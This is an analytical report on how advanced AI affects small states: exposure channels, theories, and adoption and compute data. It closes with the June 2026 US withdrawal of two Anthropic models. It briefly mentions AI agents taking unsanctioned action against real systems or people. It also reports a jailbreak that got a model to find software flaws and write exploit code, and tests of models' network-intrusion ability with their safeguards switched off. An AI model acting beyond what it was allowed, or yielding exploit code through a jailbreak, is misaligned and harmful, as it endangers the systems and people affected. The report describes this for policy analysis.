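# Small states and the geopolitics of AI: how security and economic exposure differs by country

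## What a small state is and how advanced AI reaches countries that do not build it

Small states are countries with few people and little influence on world markets. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI), so small states mostly encounter AI made elsewhere. In September 2023, Singapore told a gathering of small governments at the United Nations that autonomous weapons were already operating in the war in Ukraine, "sometimes with no human finger on the trigger" (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). It proposed that they work together to support multilateralism and international law, which it called "the only game in town" for small states.

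A *producer state* is home to the developers of leading AI systems, which in practice means the United States or China. A *dependent state* uses the systems those developers make. *Exposure* is how much a change in AI could affect a country, for better or worse. For example, a country with too few doctors is highly exposed to a good diagnostic system and may benefit greatly from it.

### Which countries count as small

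There is no agreed size limit for a small state. The Forum of Small States, an informal grouping that Singapore co-founded in 1992, uses a limit of about ten million people. It has 108 members, a majority of the UN, according to a statement by Singapore's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Visit to Singapore by Permanent Representatives to the United Nations* (2026). The Singaporean diplomat Tommy Koh used the same limit for small countries, as Tham reported in *New book edited by Tommy Koh* (2022). The limit is loose, though, as the 2026 visit included the UN ambassadors of Senegal and Zambia, which both have well over ten million people.

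The World Bank and the Commonwealth set a much lower limit of 1.5 million people, as Briguglio and Moncada note in *Small States and the Vulnerability Resilience Framework* (2022). The World Bank has made exceptions too. Its Small States Forum at one point had 48 members, five of them over the limit, according to Land Portal, an online library of policy documents. The UN's list of small island developing states, which have small economies and are highly exposed to outside shocks, includes Cuba, Haiti and the Dominican Republic, each with roughly ten million people.

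Which countries count as small depends on the population limit used. Barbados and Estonia are small under either limit. New Zealand, Singapore, Norway and Finland, with roughly five or six million people each, are small only under the higher one. Rwanda, with about fourteen million, is over both, yet its technology ministry helped Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) compile the *AI Playbook for Small States* (2024), which collects Forum members' policy experience.

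Rwanda's inclusion makes more sense if smallness is a relation between countries rather than a matter of population. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, described it that way in *Forum of Small States Reception* (2024), saying that big states can act alone and impose their will on smaller neighbours, while the Forum's members cannot. By this definition, a rich and well-armed country can still be small. The drawback is that the definition has no clear cutoff, since even Germany is small when measured against the American and Chinese lead in AI.

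A "middle power" is, roughly, a country or other jurisdiction that has regional or technical weight but does not lead in AI. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) report in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that international relations scholars have never agreed on a definition. Writers on AI have narrowed the term in different ways. Chatham House, the London think tank, applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops. Others reserve it for the most advanced economies outside those two. Schwab and colleagues reject that version because it would exclude Kenya and Nigeria, which are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in the study's sample. They include any jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy AI,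 through its market, regional standing or regulation.

The labels "small state" and "middle power" overlap, as Singapore shows. Switaj and Ping (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, list it among the middle powers of the Indo-Pacific, while *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, treats it as a small state. Both labels are defensible, but leverage probably matters more. Some dependent states can bargain over the terms on which AI reaches them, while many can only accept the terms or go without.

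### Models, chips and where they run

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Capability is hard to define in law, so legislators tend to use the amount of computation used in training as a proxy. California's Senate Bill 53 sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold to decide which countries host a frontier developer. By their estimates, no developer in France or Canada meets it, although Mistral AI trains general-purpose models in France and Cohere does so in Canada. This proxy is rough because better training methods let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations.

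*Compute* means the specialised chips and data centres on which AI runs, and a few countries hold most of it. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, and *inference*, which is running the finished model to get answers, takes some every time a user asks a question. A country without compute for training cannot make a frontier model, and if it also lacks compute for inference, it has to send its questions, and often the documents attached to them, to someone else's data centre.

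An *open-weight model* is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so anyone with enough compute can run it. Once a ministry has copied the files onto its own machines, the developer cannot take them back. The Daily Star's *Anthropic becomes a cautionary sovereign-AI fable* connects this with the appeal of Chinese open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. The ministry still needs the machines and people who can keep them running.

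### Four channels

Advanced AI can weaken a small state's security by making cyberattacks cheaper. Breaking into a well-kept network takes expertise, and the expense of skilled labour has protected many minor targets. A model that finds software flaws and writes the code to exploit them lowers that expense, so more attackers can try and more targets become worth attacking. Defenders can use the same tools, but somebody has to install the repairs, and a small state has few people who can. RSIS notes that Estonia suffered a state-linked cyberattack in 2007, long before attackers had such tools. AI agents may also cause harm without an attacker directing them. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute, which recorded nineteen events across ten test runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

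Small states are exposed to military AI when their neighbours adopt it. *AI amid the US-China Rivalry* (Colmenares-Zapata, 2025) notes that much of the basic research is public, which makes it cheaper to adapt to weapons. Cheap autonomous weapons can help a small defender as well as a large attacker, so it is uncertain which side benefits more. But a larger army can buy more of them, and a small territory leaves little room to recover from a first defeat. As with cyberattacks, AI could also make influence campaigns against small states cheaper. A foreign government that wanted to sway an election in a country of two million once needed people who could write the language convincingly. If a model can write it, the campaign costs little more than one in English. It is less clear how many votes such campaigns change.

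AI affects a country's economy whether or not the country adopts it. Suppose a foreign bank employs people in a small country to deal with its customers. If AI lets each of them handle more cases, output per worker rises and the country may win more of the bank's business. If the bank's model handles the cases alone, its head office abroad ends the contract. A large economy has other industries that can absorb the workers, but a small one tends to depend on a few exports, so losing one can remove a large part of its foreign earnings. The state also loses tax revenue, because wages it used to tax become fees to a foreign developer, whose profits accrue elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues write that these governments face companies they "cannot license or tax". That is slightly too strong, since a government can put a sales tax on digital services, but the developer's profits are mostly out of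 its reach.

When a hospital or tax office builds a service on a foreign model, the model runs in the developer's data centres, under the law of the developer's home country. If the government there orders the developer to stop serving foreigners, or the developer leaves the market for its own reasons, the service stops. In July 2025 this was still hypothetical, and RSIS quoted an Asian developer who asked, "What if the Western powers decide to turn their models off?" Within a year, the US government had ordered the American company Anthropic to block foreign nationals from two frontier models, and the block lasted 18 days, according to Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026).

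The legal instrument in such cases is an *export control*, a law that requires a government license to supply a technology to foreigners. The United States had already used export controls on chips. R Street Institute's *America Can Still Lose the AI Race* recounts how the 2025 "Diffusion Rule", since dropped, sorted countries into three tiers and put many American allies in the second, under stringent restrictions. A government can also restrict access only in part. Chicago Policy Review foresees a system in which different countries get different versions of the same American model. A country's government would notice at once if a model were missing, but it might take much longer to notice that its version was weaker.

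The last channel is voice, meaning a say in the rules. Governments and companies decide what counts as a safe model, and developers build to that standard. Everyone else receives the product after others have decided which languages to test, which harms count as serious and whom to notify when something goes wrong. Eleven states from outside the Council of Europe helped to negotiate its 2024 treaty on AI. Five were Latin American and the rest were high-income OECD members, Schwab and colleagues report. None came from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia. Cameroon and Ghana joined the negotiating committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. When IMDA asked Forum members about their difficulties with AI, they named limited funding, data and expertise, and home markets too small to give them economies of scale or much of a voice.

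Writing national rules is of limited help to a small state. Schwab and colleagues set out an argument that compliance in AI is divisible, meaning that a developer can train one model and give full documentation to European customers and a thin version to everyone else, at little extra cost. European data-protection law, by contrast, made companies rebuild systems that they then used everywhere. The counter-argument is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models calls for safety measures in the model itself, so every country gets them. If so, European rules may give a small state outside the EU some protection, although it has no say in them.

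Reducing a country's exposure through one channel can increase it through another. A government that buys the best American model to defend its networks has more to lose if access ends. Open-weight models reduce that risk, but they also give attackers the same capability, which they can run on machines that no developer monitors.

### What existing theories predict

Research on how small states cope with outside shocks is much older than frontier AI, and four strands of it yield predictions specific enough to be tested.

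*Small States in World Markets* (Katzenstein, 1985) compares seven small European democracies with five large industrial states. It argues that the small states were too dependent on trade to protect their industries and lacked the resources to transform them. So they kept their markets open, compensated those who lost out at home and adjusted quickly, relying on standing bargains between employers, unions and the state. *Small States and Small States Revisited* (Katzenstein, 2003) treats measured openness as only part of the cause and puts the weight on *perceived* vulnerability, which produced an ideology of social partnership in countries that bitter domestic conflict had divided between the wars.

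Applied to AI, Katzenstein's theory predicts that small states will admit foreign systems, pay for retraining and income support, and adjust their policies quickly. It also predicts that two equally exposed countries will behave differently if only one considers itself vulnerable. A small state that opened up without helping the people who lost out would be evidence against the theory. It is uncertain how widely the theory applies. The seven countries originally studied include Norway but not Finland, New Zealand or any small state in Asia, and Katzenstein conceded to critics of his research design that more cases would have allowed stronger conclusions. A low-income country such as Rwanda also lacks the tax base for generous compensation.

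Thorhallsson and Steinsson (2018) argue in *The Theory of Shelter* that small states cannot defend themselves alone, insure themselves against economic crises or generate enough new ideas at home, so they seek political, economic and societal shelter from larger states and international organisations. Shelter should make crises less likely, bring help during them and support recovery afterwards. Thorhallsson and Steinsson's example is the 2008 financial crisis, when Ireland, a member of the EU and the euro area, got help faster than Iceland, which belonged to neither. Foreign technology is mostly societal shelter, though an AI model used to protect a power grid is also political shelter.

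Middle East Institute's *Shelter Theory and Iceland* counts control over national resources and freedom of political manoeuvre among the things a small state gives up for protection. The provider can also leave. The United States closed its base in Iceland in 2006 and refused financial help in 2008, and Thorhallsson (2018), in *A small state in world politics*, treats these events as the start of Iceland's search for new shelter. The theory predicts that small states will get their AI through an ally or an organisation, will do better the deeper that relationship goes, and will leave or renegotiate once they give up more than they gain. This is hard to test because Thorhallsson and Steinsson call a relationship shelter only if the small state gains more than it gives up, so a relationship that leaves the state worse off is excluded instead of counting against the theory. A small state that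 pursued AI without shelter and prospered would be better evidence against the theory.

Lino Briguglio's work at the University of Malta distinguishes a country's vulnerability from its resilience. *Vulnerability* is inherent exposure to outside shocks, which Briguglio and Moncada measure by trade openness, concentration of exports, dependence on strategic imports such as food and fuel, and natural hazards. *Resilience* is the ability, built by policy, to withstand a shock or recover from it. Combining the two gives four types of country. Highly vulnerable countries are "self-made" if they have good policies and the "worst case" if they have bad ones. Less vulnerable countries are the "best case" if they govern well and the "prodigal son" if they govern badly. Small states tend to score high on vulnerability, but earlier versions of the resilience index showed no correlation with population.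 Briguglio used the term "Singapore Paradox" to describe how a highly exposed country became rich through relatively good government.

Critics replied that if Malta and Singapore do so well, the vulnerability index must be measuring the wrong thing. Briguglio and Moncada answer that outcomes depend on resilience as well as exposure. That seems right, but resilience scores rise with income per head, and rich countries can afford better institutions, so the causation may run both ways. For AI, their argument implies that equally exposed small states will fare differently depending on how well they govern. The index would need an update first, because its strategic imports do not include compute or access to models.

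The fourth theory concerns the supplier. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) start from the finding that networks tend to grow unequally, because newcomers connect to whatever is already well connected, and traffic ends up flowing through a few hubs. A state can use a hub to watch what passes through (the *panopticon effect*) or to shut others out (the *chokepoint effect*) if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that let it give the necessary orders. The United States and its allies met both conditions for SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to arrange transfers, so they could both watch and exclude. The United States could also watch internet traffic, but it had no institutions for ordering companies to cut other countries off.

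Both conditions now seem to hold for frontier models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables and Hard Truths About AI Governance* likens American control over them to China's hold on magnets and Iran's on the Strait of Hormuz. The panopticon effect is also possible wherever a government sends its documents abroad for inference. Farrell and Newman also limit their own argument, noting that oil is hard to weaponise because it has many sellers and no single point of control. Whether AI is more like SWIFT or oil depends on how close rival and open-weight models come to the frontier.

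They expect states that fear coercion to withdraw from the network, turn it against the stronger power or build another. The allies they think could build one are West European. A small state's realistic options are probably to join someone else's project, practise *hedging* (keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either), or host something the network needs, so that coercion would hurt the larger power more. RSIS recommends the last of these. Many governments instead talk about *sovereign AI*, meaning national control over some layer of the technology (chips, data centres, models, data or rules). Chatham House concludes that full self-sufficiency is out of reach even for the United States and China.

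Shelter theory implies that small states should stay close to a large provider, but weaponised interdependence implies that this closeness is the source of the danger. Both could be right if providers don't use that dependence against their allies. The Diffusion Rule placed many allies in its second tier, which is early evidence that being an ally may not be enough to protect a small state.

Colmenares-Zapata tries to work out how AI will affect small states. He starts from the realist premise that great powers maximise their influence and others adapt. Using a literature review and a panel of experts, he picked two uncertainties: how far technology for cyber operations and data manipulation advances, and how far the United States and China militarise, above all in space. Combining them gives four scenarios for 2050. If the rivalry moves into cyberspace while space stays peaceful, a small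 state should build up its cyber defences. If the rivalry escalates in both, it should protect critical infrastructure and press for rules. If the two powers disarm under international standards for data and privacy, it should take a larger diplomatic role. If they fight over space while digital technology stagnates, it should strengthen conventional as well as digital defences.

Much of this advice recurs across the scenarios, which is useful to a government that cannot influence which future arrives, but it also means that the advice depends little on the scenarios. Both uncertainties belong to the security channel. On access, Colmenares-Zapata recommends research at home and with foreign partners to reduce dependence on outside technology. None of his four futures includes a producer state withdrawing its models from friendly countries, which the United States did the year after he published.

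## How exposure is measured and how it differs between countries

Economists can estimate fairly well how much of a country's work AI could do. They have rougher figures for how many people already use AI and where the compute is, and very little data on how a country would manage if it lost access to foreign models. Large or rich countries have the best data.

### From tasks to a national score

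Nearly every estimate of job exposure uses the same method. Researchers start with a database that splits each occupation into tasks. People or a language model rate how well AI could do each task, and the researchers average those ratings to score the occupation. They then multiply each score by the occupation's share of the country's jobs and add up the results.

Suppose an accounts clerk has four tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, AI scores 0.9 for entering invoices, 0.8 for matching payments, 0.7 for answering suppliers and 0.4 for tracing discrepancies. The clerk's score is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 0.70. Now take two invented countries, one of offices and finance, the other of farming and tourism:

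| Occupation | Score | Share of jobs, office economy | Share of jobs, farm economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office clerks | 0.70 | 20% | 5% |
| Professionals and managers | 0.50 | 35% | 15% |
| Hotel and shop staff | 0.20 | 40% | 35% |
| Farm workers | 0.10 | 5% | 45% |

Office economy: (0.20 × 0.70) + (0.35 × 0.50) + (0.40 × 0.20) + (0.05 × 0.10) = 0.40

Farm economy: (0.05 × 0.70) + (0.15 × 0.50) + (0.35 × 0.20) + (0.45 × 0.10) = 0.225

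The office economy is nearly twice as exposed, but this average mixes workers AI might replace with workers it might help. An employer may need fewer clerks if AI can do almost everything they do, while a doctor can see more patients if AI can do half of the doctor's work. The simplest way to separate the two groups is by exposure score, for example by assuming that AI is likely to replace workers in occupations that score above 0.6 and assist those in occupations that score between 0.4 and 0.6. With these cutoffs, 20% of workers in the office economy are at risk of replacement and 35% are likely to get help, compared with 5% and 15% in the farm economy.

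These shares depend heavily on where the cutoffs are. Suppose a new voice system can take bookings and deal with complaints, so that hotel and shop staff now score 0.45. The share of workers in the farm economy whom AI could assist would rise from 15% to 50%, even though nobody had changed jobs.

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) broadly treats high exposure scores as a sign of automation and medium scores as a sign that AI will complement the worker. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) add a second score for features of a job that protect the worker from replacement, such as responsibility for others or how serious a mistake would be. A judge and a clerk may have equally exposed tasks, but the IMF's method puts only the clerk at high risk of replacement. This distinction is reasonable as long as law and custom keep requiring a human judge.

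Three research groups have produced the best-known exposure scores. Felten and colleagues compare the abilities that each job requires with ten areas of AI, such as image recognition. Eloundou and colleagues had both people and a language model judge whether AI could do a task as well as a human in less than half the time. Gmyrek and colleagues built the International Labour Organization (ILO) index from surveys, expert opinion and Polish data on the tasks in each occupation.

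The World Bank compared the scores across occupations and found that the ILO's 2025 index correlates at 0.78 to 0.85 with the other groups' language-model measures, and at 0.65 with Felten and colleagues' measure for image recognition. The agreement is reassuring, but the methods are so similar that they could share the same mistakes. For example, Felten and Eloundou take their job descriptions from the same American database.

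### What the job estimates show

Generative AI could replace 14.2% of jobs in high-income countries and 4.5% in low- and middle-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026). It could make another 18.7% of jobs in high-income countries and 16.2% in low- and middle-income ones substantially more productive. For each job at risk, AI could therefore help with about 1.3 others in richer countries and 3.6 in poorer ones. These ratios are the main statistical support for the view that poorer countries have more to gain from AI than to fear. However, they include every job where AI could help, whether or not the worker has a computer.

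The IMF's 2024 estimates are much higher, with about 60% of jobs in advanced economies in exposed occupations, 40% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. Much of the gap comes from the IMF's definition, which counts an occupation as exposed if it scores above the median. Countries with many office workers have many jobs in such occupations. Both institutions find that richer countries are more exposed, and that finding is more reliable than either set of percentages.

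Exposure scores also describe jobs as they are now, so they miss future AI abilities and the new jobs that AI may create. The ILO index has a further problem outside Europe, because it gives a shop assistant in Kigali the same score as one in Warsaw, even if the shop in Kigali keeps its accounts on paper. It is unclear how much this matters, because in the World Bank's survey of Nigerian firms, 21% of those that mostly kept handwritten records were adopting AI in some form, usually a chatbot on a phone.

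The World Bank found that ChatGPT has displaced jobs much more in high-income countries than in others, as exposure scores would predict. But in developing countries, employment has so far grown in the most exposed sectors.

### Who already uses AI

Microsoft publishes the widest set of national adoption figures. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It starts from anonymised data on the use of its own products and adjusts it for each country's mix of devices, internet access and population. In its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), the figure is 63.4% for Singapore, 48.6% for Norway, 43.0% for New Zealand and 7.2% for Rwanda. The United States, which builds most of the leading models, comes 21st with 31.3%.

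AI adoption among working-age people rose to 64.3% in Singapore and came close to 50% in Norway in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's data. Adoption averaged 28.8% in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. The gap between them was 12.6 percentage points, up from less than ten in the first half of 2025.

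Microsoft's measure counts someone who tried a chatbot once in three months the same as someone who works with one all day. It is also less reliable where Microsoft has less data on what people do. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) mentions Russia, Iran and parts of China as places with limited coverage.

Anthropic's usage index tracks use of its own model, Claude. It divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country scores 1 when the two shares are equal. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2. The top five countries were Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea.

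Income explains much of the pattern. Anthropic found that a 1% higher GDP per person went with 0.7% higher Claude use per person. If that relationship holds across the whole range, a country ten times as rich as another will use Claude about five times as much per person.

Anthropic measures use of only its own product, Claude, so its results depend partly on where Claude is popular. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reported that by July 2026 Australia ranked first in the world, with more than six times the expected use. In Microsoft's table for early 2026, Australia was eleventh. Norway was third in that table but was not in Anthropic's original top five. Singapore and New Zealand rank high on both measures, so their high adoption is unlikely to be an artefact of either company's data.

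### Why exposed countries tend to be better prepared

High exposure and high preparedness often go together because they have the same causes. An educated population, reliable electricity, fast internet and courts that enforce contracts bring a country many office jobs, and they also help it adopt AI and retrain workers. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index, first published in 2024, scores 174 economies on digital infrastructure, skills and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. Rich countries score well in all four areas, and Singapore ranked first.

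The correlation is therefore partly built into the measures. The index also has no component for whether a foreign supplier or government could cut off a country's access to AI models, which is important for small states. Singapore can rank first and still depend on American companies for the most capable models.

Preparedness seems to affect adoption much more than exposure does. In April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, against 0.7% in low-income ones. The World Bank puts this difference at 36-fold, while exposure differs only about threefold. Something else, such as income, skills, connections or language, must explain the remaining factor of 12. The true factor is probably somewhat smaller, because the data count internet addresses, and people in rich countries often use ChatGPT on several devices.

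In Microsoft's figures, about 70% of people in the Global North have basic digital skills, against 48% in the Global South. Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share with these skills gives about 39% in the North and 32% in the South. The comparison is rough because the age groups differ, but it suggests that people with these skills use AI at fairly similar rates in both regions. If so, a poor country may gain more from teaching people to use computers than from any policy specific to AI.

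Some countries may be exposed to AI but unprepared for it. A small state that has attracted foreign call centres or back offices can have a large share of exposed jobs without the tax base or universities that usually accompany such jobs. Averages for "high-income" or "developing" countries will not identify these states.

### Where the compute and the leading models are

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the EU 5%, according to the Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025). That leaves about 5% for every other country. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also puts the American and Chinese total at 90% in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. So do Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*

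These three estimates may all come from one source. Woodward and Rogoyski cite CNAS, which cites data that the research group Epoch AI published in June 2025. The Paris Peace Forum's numbers probably come from the same data. The gap between the two leaders and everyone else is so large that moderate errors would not change the conclusion, but the exact shares are well over a year old.

The United States also has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to MeriTalk's report on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. The number of data centres is a poorer measure of compute, because one site can hold hundreds of times as many AI chips as another.

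American and Chinese companies have also developed virtually all of the top-ranked models, according to CNAS. It used the July 2026 rankings from LMArena, a public site where users vote on which of two answers is better. On general tests, the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, MeriTalk reported.

The gap can be much wider for particular skills. In July 2026, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a simulated company network that took 32 steps to break into fully. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed all the steps once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models did so six or seven times in ten. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary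 users would have found those models less capable of attacks.

How easily a country could switch suppliers depends on the task. A ministry that uses AI to translate documents could probably replace an American model with a Chinese or open-weight one and lose little. A cyber defence agency could lose a lot by switching, assuming that models that are good at finding ways into a network are also good at finding what to repair.

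Many governments are trying to reduce this dependence. In April, CNAS launched its *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) to track government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. It began with 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, according to *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (consensusdrift), a newsletter by Pablo Chavez, who co-wrote the index. By the August update, it covered 184 projects in 67 countries. Infrastructure such as data centres and supercomputers makes up 59% of them, models 32% and data 9%.

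Ten governments account for about 90% of the investment that governments have disclosed, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. CNAS warns that these totals mix announced plans with money already spent, so the ranking partly reflects who makes the largest announcements. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

Most of the projects still rely on foreign companies. More than three-fifths disclose a foreign partner, and about half of all projects involve an American company. Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies 45% of the infrastructure projects. A government that builds a data centre to avoid American cloud services therefore usually fills it with American chips. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% between April and August, which suggests some change, although some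 of those governments may simply not have named their partner.

Small and poor states have only just begun to appear in the index. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) lists ten newcomers in the first half of 2026, all lower- or middle-income economies. They include the Dominican Republic, with the first project in the Caribbean, and Papua New Guinea, with the first in the Pacific. Forty percent of the countries in the index have a single project. A count of projects weighs a national supercomputer and a small language model equally, so it is better evidence of how many governments are worried than of how much independence they have gained.

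### Who can respond to an attack

There is no good international measure of how well a country could handle AI-assisted cyberattacks. The usual substitute is the number of computer security incident response teams, which investigate breaches and help contain them. Before the November 2026 AI safety summit in Barbados, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that high-income countries had 500 such teams and low-income countries only six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026).

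The World Development Report, which Gill cited, makes a different comparison. The World Bank counts more than 500 teams in high-income countries, but its figure of six is the number of low-income countries with a team in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, the main international association in the field. A low-income country with three member teams would count once, and one whose only team had not joined would not count. The figures apparently come from the World Bank's *Digital First Responders* (2024), so they are older than they look.

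The shortage is still real. Six is a little under a quarter of the about 26 low-income countries. That fits another World Bank estimate, reported in Biometric Update's *World Bank experts urge more investment in DPI security resilience*, that only 20% of low-income countries have a fully functional team.

The count is less useful for small states that are not poor. Barbados belongs to the high-income group, which has 500 teams, but most of those teams are in much larger countries and many work for banks or technology companies. Small states that are not among the poorest can still suffer serious attacks. Costa Rica, which has about five million people, declared a national emergency in 2022 because of a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock up data and demand payment.

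### Six countries compared

The table below compares six countries on the same indicators. The job figures are World Bank averages for each country's income group, and the adoption figures come from Microsoft.

| | New Zealand | Singapore | Norway | Estonia | Barbados | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population, millions (approx.) | 5 | 6 | 6 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 14 |
| Income group | High | High | High | High | High | Low |
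| Jobs AI may replace (group average) | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| Jobs AI may assist (group average) | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 18.7% | 16.2% |
| Working-age people using AI, early 2026 | 43.0% | 63.4% | 48.6% | Not listed | Not listed | 7.2% |
| Rise since first half of 2025, percentage points | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.3 | Not listed | Not listed | 1.2 |
| In Anthropic's original top five for Claude use | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |

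The job figures are the weakest part of the table. Singapore and Barbados get the same numbers because both are assigned the average for high-income countries, although Singapore's economy is closer to the invented office economy and Barbados depends heavily on tourism. National data would probably raise Singapore's figures and lower Barbados's. The average used for Rwanda also includes middle-income countries, so it may overstate the exposure of a country where most people farm.

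National AI adoption rates differ widely. A working-age person in Singapore is almost nine times as likely to use AI as one in Rwanda. Rwanda's use grew by a fifth, faster than in the three richer countries with data, but from such a low base that the gap in percentage points still widened. On a straight-line projection, Rwanda would take decades to reach Norway's current level. That is probably too pessimistic, because earlier digital technologies tended to spread slowly at first and then quickly.

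### When one company matters more than the average

A national average can obscure a country's largest risk. Suppose one foreign bank in the invented office economy employs 1% of workers and pays 20% of all taxes. If its staff score 0.50, they add only 0.005 (0.01 × 0.50) to the national score of 0.40. If the bank replaced them with AI and moved its profits abroad, the government would lose a fifth of its tax revenue, a risk that the national score barely reflects.

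Ireland is an example of this kind of concentration. Corporation tax brings in more than a quarter of the Irish state's tax revenue, and in recent years ten multinational groups, most of them American technology or pharmaceutical companies, have paid more than half of it. Ten groups therefore provide at least an eighth of Irish tax revenue, and much of that depends on where they choose to record profits and hold patents. An occupational index measures neither the concentration nor the dependence on these choices.

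AI could raise or lower Ireland's tax revenue. If it makes the American technology companies in Ireland more profitable, the Irish government may collect more tax without doing anything. But if a change in American tax law, or a shift in which companies lead in AI, moved those profits elsewhere, the state could lose the revenue even if Irish workers kept their jobs. Ireland's receipts have risen strongly, so it is not yet evidence that AI can cause a fiscal crisis. It is an example of how a small, rich and well-run state can depend on a handful of foreign companies, yet it would look safe on the usual indicators because it is rich and has high AI use (it was fourth in Microsoft's table).

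Islands that depend on tourism may face a similar risk. If travellers start to let AI assistants choose where they go, an island's income will depend partly on what a few foreign systems recommend. No current index covers this risk, and these islands look safe because cooks and cleaners have low exposure scores.

### Why the smallest states are missing

Microsoft's table for early 2026 covers 147 economies, as does the September edition, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). By comparison, the UN has 193 members. The table omits Estonia, Latvia, Iceland, Malta, Mauritius and Fiji. The only Caribbean island countries it includes are Cuba, Haiti, the Dominican Republic and Jamaica, each with well over two million people.

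Some of the small economies in the table have no real figure of their own. Guyana, Suriname, French Guiana and Venezuela all have exactly 10.3%, and their figures also matched in both earlier periods. Guyana is in an oil boom and Venezuela has been through an economic collapse, so identical adoption is very unlikely. Microsoft seems to have given all four the same regional estimate. Twelve West African countries likewise share 10.1%. Without these shared figures, the table would have no data for any economy of fewer than about two million people.

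Sampling is one reason small countries can be missing from data on AI use. In one comparison, Anthropic kept only countries with at least 200 conversations in its sample. Barbados has about 190,000 of the world's roughly 5.3 billion working-age people, so a sample of a million conversations would include about 35 from Barbados if its people used Claude at the average rate. To reach 200, they would have to use it at almost six times that rate, which is higher than Singapore's rate in 2025. Estonia, with about 860,000 working-age people, would reach 200 if its usage rate were only about 25% above average.

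The gaps also bias conclusions about small states in general. The states with good data are mostly rich and successful, such as Singapore, Norway and New Zealand, so an average that relies on them will make the whole group look better prepared than it is. Microsoft and Anthropic cannot easily fix this, because more precise figures for a tiny population might reveal what individual users do. A government with a recent labour-force survey can fill part of the gap itself by multiplying its own employment shares by the ILO's published occupation scores, as in the example of the two invented economies.

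## The American withdrawal of two frontier models in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for 18 days. Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched the models off for everyone. This was the first real case by which to judge the risk of losing access to a foreign model.

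### From the letter to the return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), only the most skilled human experts can match Mythos 5 at finding and exploiting software flaws.

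Researchers at Amazon then found a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's side through David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, who said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that in its own tests, weaker models, including one from Moonshot AI, found the same flaws. If so, keeping Fable from foreigners gave little protection against this technique.

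Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. Lutnick required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reported that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters, which also saw the letter, reported that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Both reports can be correct if Lutnick named the users he feared without explaining what the models could do for them, which is how Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* interprets the letter.

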